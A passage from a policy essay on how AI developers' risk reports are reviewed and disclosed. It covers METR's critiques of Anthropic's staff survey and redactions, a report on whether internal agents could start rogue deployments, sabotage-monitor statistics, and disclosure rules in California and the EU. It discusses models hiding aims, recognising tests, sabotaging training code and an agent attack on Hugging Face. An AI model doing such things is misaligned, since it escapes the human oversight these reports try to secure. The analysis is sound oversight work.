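Staff could see from the survey's title which safety level was at stake, and from its opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor issue but thought it might nudge employees to underrate the model.

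The result of none out of 16 also differed from the staff's first answers. According to the model's public system card, three had originally called it likely that the model could do the job, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to believe that anyone had applied strong pressure, and it rated the issue as minor. That rating seems lenient, because Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk and so could correct only misunderstandings that had overstated the risk.

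One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them in its statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and rated this a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not answer directly. The correction hardly changes the numbers, but it means Anthropic's statement about all the participants was wrong.

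METR considered the small sample a minor issue. If one in ten of the company's researchers believed the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them nearly one time in five (0.9 to the power of 16 is about 0.19). METR had a more serious doubt about whether employees can judge such things at all, which a bigger sample would not have fixed. It had learned from its own randomised trials with software developers to distrust what people report about the effect of AI on their work, and it was especially sceptical about models that respondents had not used much.

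### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic's private correspondence helped because it included an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, but METR still needed evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and in months of public use no one had credibly reported it doing so.

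Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some of the issues as critical if the answers had been inadequate. So even with confidential access, METR accepted the conclusion partly because of things anyone could observe. But evidence from months of uneventful use exists only after a release. If Anthropic had relied on the same survey to decide whether to release a more capable model, a wrong answer might have done serious damage.

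METR published two versions of the review. The updated one assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer in its report and add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. METR recommended that people read the original, which assessed the report as Anthropic had first written it.

Later documents may also reflect METR's advice. Anthropic's system card for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections on survey results, the model's shortcomings compared with research staff, and the trajectory of its capabilities. The company's August risk report has a section on an updated threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic might have made these changes without METR's advice.

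### Which objections needed confidential access

In the table, "yes" means a reader could have raised the objection using the report, the system card or other published work. The ratings are METR's. The last column is a judgement based on where METR's reviews and their appendices mention private material.

| Review | Objection | METR's rating | Could a public reader have raised it? |
|---|---|---|---|
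| Pilot | The model might hide bad aims without any written reasoning | Significant | Partly. The argument is public, but METR learned about the training pressure privately |
| Pilot | The model may know when it is being tested | Significant | Yes |
| Pilot | Anthropic did not explain how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage | Significant | Yes |
| Pilot | Issues in the earlier draft that Anthropic fixed | 6 significant and 17 minor in that draft, some of which remained | Cannot be determined, because the review does not list the ones it dropped |
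| Opus 4.6 | The model may recognise that tests are artificial | Significant | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | Known misbehaviour suggests that the tests missed more | Significant | Yes, though METR also had some private details |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic did not directly measure how well the model reasons without writing it down | Significant | Yes, though METR's unreleased tests strengthened the point |
| Opus 4.6 | The case should depend on no other major developer using Claude at scale | Significant | Yes, by comparison with the pilot report |
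| Opus 4.6 | Good behaviour by Opus 4.5 is weak evidence about Opus 4.6 | Minor | Partly. METR relied on private details of the training |
| Opus 4.6 | The scan of training tasks failed on 4 per cent of them | Minor | No |
| Opus 4.6 | The covert sabotage test had flaws | Minor | No |
| Automated research | AI research may not be a good early proxy for other fields | Significant | Yes |
| Automated research | AI could speed up research greatly without fully automating it | Significant | Yes |
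| Automated research | Employees may judge the model's abilities badly | Significant | Yes, from METR's published trial |
| Automated research | The survey had no answer lower than "<50%" | Significant | Partly. The 50 per cent line was public, but METR got the list of answers privately |
| Automated research | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant | No |
| Automated research | Following up only five people may have biased the result | Minor | Yes, from the system card |
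| Automated research | The survey's title and wording may have steered the answers | Minor | No |
| Automated research | Sixteen responses are too few | Minor | Yes |
| Automated research | The report left out the word "modest" | Minor | No |

METR's original review of the automated research section raised nine objections. A public reader could have raised five of them in full and one in part. The other three required access to the survey form or private answers about it. None of those three was enough to change METR's view of the conclusion, and anyone could have raised the strongest objections to the reasoning.

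This counts against the premise that whether a conclusion holds depends on confidential material. But it is much easier to see that a published sentence supports an objection after someone has raised the objection. METR's staff read these reports alongside the internal reviews, which may have shown them where to look. A fair test would give the same public text to a team without access to unpublished material and compare the results, but no one appears to have run one.

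Public readers do make objections of this kind. Mowshowitz, who read the public version of Anthropic's August report, complained that the report conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged. The DeepMind reviewers had found the same fault without access to unpublished material.

The table also doesn't show one advantage of access. It contains only the objections that remained after Anthropic answered METR's questions, and a public reader would also have raised the ones those answers resolved. An official who received a public critique would need either access or a reply from the company to tell which objections were of that kind.

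### Checking the redactions

A reviewer who has seen both the public and unredacted versions of a report can tell the public whether the redacted passages matter. METR assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria for the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report.

1. Scope: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave in public?
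3. Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: do any of the redactions bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic removed small amounts of technical detail from the pilot report, including some about how it filtered its training data. METR found the redactions reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of what it had removed about the differences between models, because METR's own judgement depended on that information. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power and some details of how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed. It withheld the estimate and the details from readers, which METR thought was right.

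Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR noted that one of the first four contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR would also have added "operational security" to the label on the public safety redaction. It thought Anthropic could have published some of one passage with little downside, but judged that disclosing the rest would have harmed the company without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

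These checks cover only passages that a company writes into its report and then removes. The automated research section had no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on an unpublished survey and on internal monitoring. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out, so the redaction check did not cover the survey form, from which METR drew several of its criticisms. A reviewer's statement that the redactions were harmless should also cover supporting evidence that never appeared in the report.

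### When the redacted evidence decided the question

METR's reviews of the August 2026 report are much better evidence for the insurance argument. They also show how much access can vary between sections of a report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

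METR had far more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. Over about eleven weeks, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its own early warning threshold by then. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

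METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help with the research was probably a large part of the reason. It was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. It also warned that the estimate might be too high, for instance if the gains were limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the risk. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that its assessment did not achieve evidence transparency, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

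Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that they make it harder for others to "check METR's work", but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risk. This is a better reason for secrecy than an insurer usually has. It was also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public and had a very valuable lead over its competitors.

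Some outsiders had already guessed that progress was accelerating, including Mowshowitz, who wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had seemed obvious to him. He conceded that someone who looked only at publicly released models could have argued that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but said that data on internal models ruled this out. He also noted that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Informed people therefore drew different conclusions from the public evidence, and the unpublished evidence changed the minds of some who saw it.

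Even with access to unpublished material, METR reported disagreement among its staff and considerable uncertainty about how to combine the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing about her colleagues' work, went further than the review and thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold.

This review probably differed from the earlier ones because it dealt with a different kind of claim. Readers can judge from the report itself whether a survey of 16 people supports a conclusion. To check how quickly a company's research is speeding up, they would need measurements that mostly exist only inside the company. A regulator deciding which parts of a report to leave to outsiders could first sort the claims by whether checking them requires the company's internal data.

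### The Frontier Risk Report's access to four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Because METR wrote the assessment itself, it did not have to follow a company's choice of arguments and evidence.

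Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved the unpublished information that METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. METR also drew on a test of internal monitoring at one of the companies.

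The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small edits in response to their comments. The report concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Under the terms of the Opus 4.6 review, a company could have blocked such a finding.

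METR was frank about the weaknesses of the arrangement.

- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public.
- Companies could redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR disclosed this only when it thought a redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that a subjective judgement.
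- METR needed good relations with the companies, and this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities.

A company's ability to leave silently is the most serious of these. All four companies stayed, but if one had left after METR found something alarming, the public might have read a report on three companies without learning that a fourth had taken part. The lack of comparisons is also a loss for a regulator, since comparing competitors is one of the main ways insurance supervisors decide where to look. METR's restraint about unflattering claims is easier to defend, because a reviewer should leave out weak and irrelevant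 points anyway, but readers cannot tell whether METR applied the same standard to flattering claims.

### Voluntary access compared with legal powers

METR obtained everything described here because a company agreed to provide it. Anthropic answered dozens of questions, handed over embarrassing details and corrected its report. An unwilling company could refuse a review altogether, and one company's good conduct does not show how the others would behave.

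An insurance supervisor who gets a vague answer can demand to see the contract. When METR received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up with five employees, it could ask for more but had no right to the messages themselves. Nor could it require more than the single employee interview in the pilot. A supervisor could have chosen whom to interview and insisted on enough interviews to find inconsistencies.

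METR also has less power than a supervisor to act on a finding. It can publish the finding and withhold its agreement, which seems to have persuaded Anthropic to rewrite arguments and promise corrections. But METR cannot order anyone to repeat a survey or to treat a warning threshold as crossed. When it concluded in November that Anthropic had plausibly passed such a threshold months earlier, the company remained free to disagree. A supervisor with the same evidence could have required stronger safeguards while the two sides argued.

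One clear advantage of voluntary review for the public is that METR publishes its reasons. An insurance supervisor that found the same faults would normally have to keep them secret. Legal powers would not automatically remove the pressure to stay on good terms with the company, as the regulators' deference to Equitable Life showed. But a supervisor does not need the company's consent to review it again the following year. METR does not charge for its work, according to Scripps News, but it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models.

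The terms have improved quickly. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in the spring of 2026, and by October it had agreed to let METR staff working inside the company publish without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. The company granted these terms voluntarily, so it could presumably decline to renew them. Anyone judging whether a review was adequate should therefore check the terms in force during the review, especially whether the company could have stopped the reviewer from publishing a different conclusion.

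## Deciding what evidence to publish

If Anthropic had published the staff survey form that METR criticised, it probably would not have helped a competitor or an attacker, and any reader could have raised objections that only METR was in a position to raise. A description of how testers got past a safeguard, by contrast, could help an attacker. Much of the evidence for a risk report falls between these two cases, and the developer has to decide whether to publish each piece.

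### What makes a claim checkable

Suppose a risk report contains this invented sentence.

> Extensive testing shows that our monitoring is highly effective at detecting sabotage by our models.

Readers cannot check the sentence because the company hasn't explained what it counts as sabotage, how many tests it ran or how often the monitoring failed. A version with these details would be longer.

> Our monitoring catches at least 95 per cent of attempts by Model X to insert a hidden fault into the code we use for training. In March we instructed the model to make 200 such attempts, with the tools and permissions it normally has here. The monitor missed 5. In a February test it had missed 31 of 200, and we then changed its instructions. The monitor checks every change the model makes to training code, and an engineer also reads about 40 per cent of them. We will withdraw this claim if the model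 gains a way to change training code without the monitor checking the change. The appendix shows five attempts chosen at random. We have removed the monitor's instructions, which take up half a page, because a model or an attacker could use them to avoid detection.

| What the report gives | In the invented example | What a reader can now ask |
|---|---|---|
| A defined claim | At least 95 per cent of attempts to hide a fault in training code | Does the company elsewhere treat this figure as covering every kind of sabotage? |
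| Methods | The model followed instructions to sabotage the code | Would a model that chose sabotage for itself hide it better? |
| Sample size | 200 attempts | Is that enough to support "at least 95 per cent"? |
| Results | 5 missed, with five random examples | Were the faults hard to spot? |
| Failed tests | 31 of 200 missed in February | Did the company use new tasks in March? |
| Conditions of internal use | An engineer reads 40 per cent of changes | What protects the other 60 per cent when the monitor fails? |
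| Marked redactions | Half a page, with the reason | Could the missing text change the count? |

The monitor missed 2.5 per cent of the 200 attempts, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent. The company's figures therefore don't quite establish its claim, which allows a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. It should either run a larger test or claim only that the monitor catches 90 per cent of attempts. Readers couldn't have found this problem in the vague version of the claim.

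The February test also matters because it affects how readers should interpret the March result. If the company adjusted the monitor after studying 200 attempts and then tested it on the same 200, the March result would overstate how well the monitor handles new attempts. A reader who didn't know about the February failure would have no reason to ask whether the company had reused the attempts.

Leaving out failed tests can mislead readers even if the company adjusts nothing between tests. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of attempts. In a test of 50 attempts, it has about a one in nine chance of missing two or fewer, an observed miss rate of 4 per cent or less. A company that ran ten such tests would have about a 69 per cent chance of getting at least one result that good. If it published only its best test, readers could underestimate the miss rate even though every number in the report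 was accurate.

Outsiders may be unable to check even a precise claim. OpenAI said its external testers had confirmed that the final version of GPT-5.5 blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a way of getting past the model's safeguards). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly run the tests needed to verify this. The claim was specific enough to be proved false, unlike a description such as "highly effective", but readers had to rely on OpenAI's word.

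Developers can use an existing format for this evidence. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions STREAM, a standard for the information companies should share to show that their evaluations were rigorous. At the time, STREAM focused on chemical and biological weapons.

### What full trial reports showed about Tamiflu

A case from medicine tests how much the details matter. Public health agencies have stockpiled and recommended the flu drugs oseltamivir (sold as Tamiflu) and zanamivir (Relenza). Some of the evidence on whether they prevent complications came from the manufacturers' own analyses. *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors*, a review of earlier reviews, judged these analyses to be of limited quality and partly based on unpublished material not submitted for peer review. Faults in one of the analyses, from 2003, led a team at Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence,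 to rely instead on clinical study reports. These are detailed accounts of individual trials that manufacturers prepare for regulators.

For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) obtained 107 of these reports from the two manufacturers and the European Medicines Agency. They formally analysed 46 trials with just over 24,000 participants, and found evidence of selective reporting for both drugs. Their main findings on treating adults with oseltamivir were as follows.

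- Symptoms began to ease 16.8 hours sooner, after 6.3 days instead of 7.
- The drug had no significant effect on admissions to hospital.
- It caused one extra case of nausea for every 28 people treated, and one extra case of vomiting for every 22.
- It appeared to prevent one case of pneumonia for every 100 people treated, but this counted cases that patients had reported and nobody had verified. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant.

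The pneumonia result is the most useful for anyone designing an AI risk report. A summary could have stated that the drug reduced pneumonia and cited a statistically significant figure. To see the weakness, a reader needed to know what the trials had counted as pneumonia, and no trial had defined it. The conclusion depended on the diagnostic form, which looks like a minor administrative document. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the treatment trials did not settle whether the drug prevents complications, a more cautious answer than the manufacturers' analyses had encouraged.

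Full reports did not end the argument over oseltamivir. The Cochrane team analysed everyone enrolled in the trials, including people who turned out not to have influenza, and concluded that the drug had no specific antiviral effect. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later analysis, funded by the manufacturer Roche, which also found that the drug shortened symptoms by about a day. It found this benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, as one would expect if the drug acts on the virus. The two teams roughly agreed on the size of the effect but disagreed about whether it was antiviral. According to a later review, *Drugs for Influenza Treatment*, researchers still had not definitively shown an effect on serious complications, hospital admissions or deaths.

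AI developers should expect something similar if they publish more. Experts with the same test results may still disagree about the risk, but the public will be able to see what they disagree about. The case also shows a limit of confidential review. The European regulator already held some of the reports, but whatever its staff concluded from them, doctors who read only the journals could not see what the Cochrane team later saw.

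### Cotra's argument for evidence before verification

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. People in the field were discussing how third parties might verify promises to slow down, or audit companies' safety cases. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this discussion was premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argued roughly as follows.

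1. A third party can verify only claims that are precise enough to be true or false.
2. Companies' claims about loss of control, the risk that humans become unable to control AI systems, are too general for that. No company has made public claims that cover all the important questions.
3. Better drafting alone would not solve the problem, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a test of alignment may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests.
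4. The more urgent need is therefore to produce much more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. Shared standards can come later, and verification with them.

An evaluator that accepted this argument would work more like a scientist than an auditor. It would form hypotheses about the risk and look for many kinds of evidence for and against them. It would also aim for evidence transparency, publishing its evidence so that outside scientists could form their own views. They would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

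Cotra expects three benefits. The first is shared knowledge between companies, which need to know one another's safety practices in detail to adopt them. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share these details privately, so they learn mainly from what the others publish. Researchers at AI companies tell her that they read their rivals' risk reports for practical ideas, but the reports rarely go into enough detail. In the invented report, for example, the developer has redacted the monitor's instructions, the half-page that another company would most like to copy.

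The second benefit is that scientists outside the companies could help set standards. At present they know too little about what happens inside to do so. Like everyone else, they would suffer in a catastrophe, but they have much less to gain than employees from faster progress, so Cotra thinks the industry would balance safety and speed differently if they took part.

Publishing evidence would also let people judge the evaluators' work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company could choose a friendly evaluator without much embarrassment. For example, a reader can argue that METR rated one fault in Anthropic's survey too leniently, but only because METR published a description of the fault and the reasons for its rating.

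Cotra accepts that third parties will not publish all their evidence, because they have limited time and must negotiate redactions. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. This may be too optimistic, since the wording of a prompt can affect what an analysis finds.

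Cotra's argument is most convincing for the risk she has in mind, because whether a model would resist human control is still an open scientific question. But an auditor could verify today whether an engineer reads 40 per cent of the changes to training code, and Cotra does consider verification a valuable role. A regulator could therefore ask for more evidence on the open questions without postponing audits of simple factual ones.

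### The reply that the best evidence cannot be published

The evidence most useful to outsiders assessing a risk may also be the most useful to a competitor or an attacker. For example, soon after Cotra's essay appeared, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of research. These redactions were much more serious than a few missing prompts because they removed evidence on the most important question.

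Secrecy can also weaken the confidential review. Another post on Cotra's blog, *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to misalignment. It could ask about dangers it already had in mind, but it could not ask a company to describe its whole training process and then follow up on anything that looked odd. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of a door that might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff also reviewed the companies' answers.

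For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. When a wider range of colleagues could do so, they raised many considerations the group had missed. The insurance comparison leaves out this reason to publish. An actuary can work alone using an established method, but people studying a poorly understood risk need to talk to others, and confidentiality rules limit who they can talk to.

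In the post, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that everyone should ideally see roughly what any AI researcher can see, except for some protected material such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customer data. This would be part of an agreement between the United States and China. The group concedes that it would nearly eliminate the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead, and expects a more limited system that relies on third-party auditing.

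A developer often has options between full publication and silence. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest several in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* A company can publish a rough or normalised figure instead of its exact use of computing power. It can tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. They also say that a company can usually describe the training methods meant to make a model behave well without exposing a weakness, but often cannot safely describe the specific safeguards meant to catch violations.

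When evidence must stay secret, the evaluator can still explain how much the secrecy matters. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms that Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, announced for its work inside OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can judge. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that.

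Companies may also differ about what is too sensitive to publish. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time. These figures may be less revealing than the ones Anthropic withheld, but their release suggests that a regulator shouldn't accept without question a company's view that measurements of its progress must stay secret.

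Some claims need a reviewer with access to confidential information, but that gives a company no reason to withhold a survey form, a sample size or a failed test.

### What California makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish their safety frameworks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

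The law does not require those summaries to contain the details needed to check a claim. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, notes that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. The vetoed 2024 bill had gone further, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mentions requirements to disclose testing among the provisions that legislators removed. Under the new law, a summary could probably include the invented sentence about "extensive testing" as long as it was not materially misleading.

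The rule on redactions is better. A company that removes text, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. This lets readers see where the gaps are. The company must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

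California treats internal use differently. A developer must describe in its public framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, but it sends summaries of the assessments to Cal OES in confidence. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, but the law does not require a similar report on the internal-use assessments.

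An earlier version of the bill required companies to publish these assessments. The committee's analysis lists the removal of this requirement among several changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Another change removed a requirement for independent audits of companies' compliance, starting in 2030.

The legislature said it made the assessments confidential because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to remove some passages, but a weak one for keeping entire summaries secret. The same law lets companies redact their public documents for public safety, and it could have applied that rule to the summaries on internal use as well. According to Charnock and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

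### What the EU Code sends to the AI Office

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. A company can sign it to help show that it complies with the AI Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. Signatories write a Model Report, the Code's version of a risk report, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and lists conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report's section on evaluations must include the following:

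- All results relevant to understanding the risks, with comparisons to human performance where they apply.
- How the company ran and scored the evaluations, what the tasks were, and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability.
- At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks for them.
- The access and resources that the company gave to its own evaluation teams and to independent ones.

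This is close to a complete specification for a checkable report. The random samples are especially valuable because they let others interpret a result without relying on examples the company picked. A company that uses independent evaluators must include any available reports from them, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to existing confidentiality duties.

The main reader, however, is the AI Office. It receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report can be redacted only where national security law requires it. If the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim report, it can send the full one up to 15 business days later. EU confidentiality rules protect what the company sends. The public gets summaries of frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary".

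| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Full frameworks, apart from redactions, and summaries of risk assessments at release | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, as necessary |
| What the authority sees in confidence | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Frameworks and Model Reports in full |
| Detail about tests | Summaries of results | All relevant results, methods and random samples |
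| Redactions | The company must describe and justify them in public documents | None in the authority's copy, except for national security |
| Regular updates | Every three months for internal use, or another reasonable schedule | At least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |

California therefore guarantees the public more information than the EU Code does, but the EU authority receives far more than California's. Neither arrangement gives outside experts enough information to review the reports for the AI Office. A better rule would require companies to publish the Model Report itself and, as California requires, to mark and explain their redactions. The company would already have written the document, so the extra work would mainly be deciding what to remove. The AI Office would keep the full copy and could check whether the redactions were justified.

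### Publishing evidence about internal use

Internal use deserves separate attention because outsiders can test a released model but not one that only employees can use. Charnock and colleagues also include publicly available models if the company uses them for privileged tasks, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. This is sensible, since a public chatbot poses a different risk when it can edit the code that trains its successor.

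The paper proposes disclosures in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A company might report, for example, whether its models typically work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with four questions that they think would provide significant benefits at little cost or risk to the company.

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
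2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ, broadly, from those of public models in relevant fields?
3. Which safety mitigations apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Only the fourth question requires a number. A company could answer the third with a list of safeguards and no evidence that any of them work. The longer version of the proposal partly makes up for this by including a question about how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards. A regulator that adopted the short list should add that question and ask for the number of attempts and failures.

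The paper takes the possible harms of disclosure seriously. If a company revealed that it had moved much more computing power to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. Pressure to publish could also discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it might have to disclose what it found. The paper proposes that companies publish a general report and give more detailed confidential reports to regulators or trusted evaluators. But for now it leaves companies to decide which information goes in which report, even though this is the decision on which they have the strongest conflict of interest.

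It suggests a report after every significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. To save work, companies could publish redacted versions of the reports they already have to write for California and New York. That would give the public roughly what the earlier draft of SB 53 would have.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify and that a developer could understate its risks. But they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because others can later hold a published statement against them. This will deter a company only if someone can eventually check the statement against the facts.

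### Reported and measured pollution

The United States has long published companies' own figures about a danger. Facilities that make, process or use certain toxic chemicals must report each year how much they release into the air, water and soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory covered 581 chemicals when the US Government Accountability Office described it in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*.

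*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the chemical concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always show similar ones.

The study also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Under Benford's law, the standard version of this pattern, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. When the monitors' measurements of a chemical showed a similar decline from low digits to high ones, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports to show it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not. De Marchi and Hamilton took this as a sign that plants were not reporting accurate estimates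 of their emissions of the two chemicals.

Careless estimates or rounding could produce an odd pattern of digits even if nobody lied. Monitors may also pick up pollution from sources that do not have to report, so their readings can differ from honest reports. The study's evidence therefore gives stronger grounds for doubting the figures than for identifying a dishonest plant.

Still, the published figures made both checks possible. Plants that used more than a set amount of a listed chemical generally had to report quantities on a standard form, although some could file a simpler one. Researchers could therefore look for patterns across many plants. The EPA makes similar comparisons and, according to its page *TRI data quality*, its staff contact the facilities that report the largest increases or decreases from the previous year. Nobody could make such comparisons with AI risk reports written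 in prose, each with its own tests and thresholds. If developers reported a few standard numbers, such as the share of code changes that a person reviews, a sudden jump would be easy to spot.

The first-digit test needs many standard numbers, and the handful of frontier AI developers would produce too few. Comparing reported figures with independent measurements is more useful, but it requires an equivalent of the EPA's monitors. Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, but independent measurements of internal use usually have to come from someone with access, such as an embedded evaluator who repeats 50 of the 200 sabotage attempts or counts how many code changes an engineer actually read. A risk report could therefore state beside each important figure whether anyone outside the company has measured the same thing, and what they found.

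## Making companies and regulators answer criticism

Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95 per cent of sabotage attempts, and a statistician explains in a blog post that a test of 200 attempts is too small to support the figure. She is right, but the developer can still repeat the claim in its next report. Her criticism will have an effect only if four things happen.

1. Someone notices the fault. (She has done this.)
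2. Someone with authority over the developer hears about it and understands it.
3. The developer has to reply.
4. A bad reply, or none, costs the developer something.

Publishing a risk report helps mainly with the first step. When METR criticised Anthropic's reports, the company had already agreed to the review, and it corrected some of the faults. The statistician has no such agreement, and no official has to read her post.

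### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. Many observers thought Congress was neglecting oversight because it did little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that relying on fire alarms could be more effective, because complainants do much of the work and draw attention to decisions that have hurt someone.

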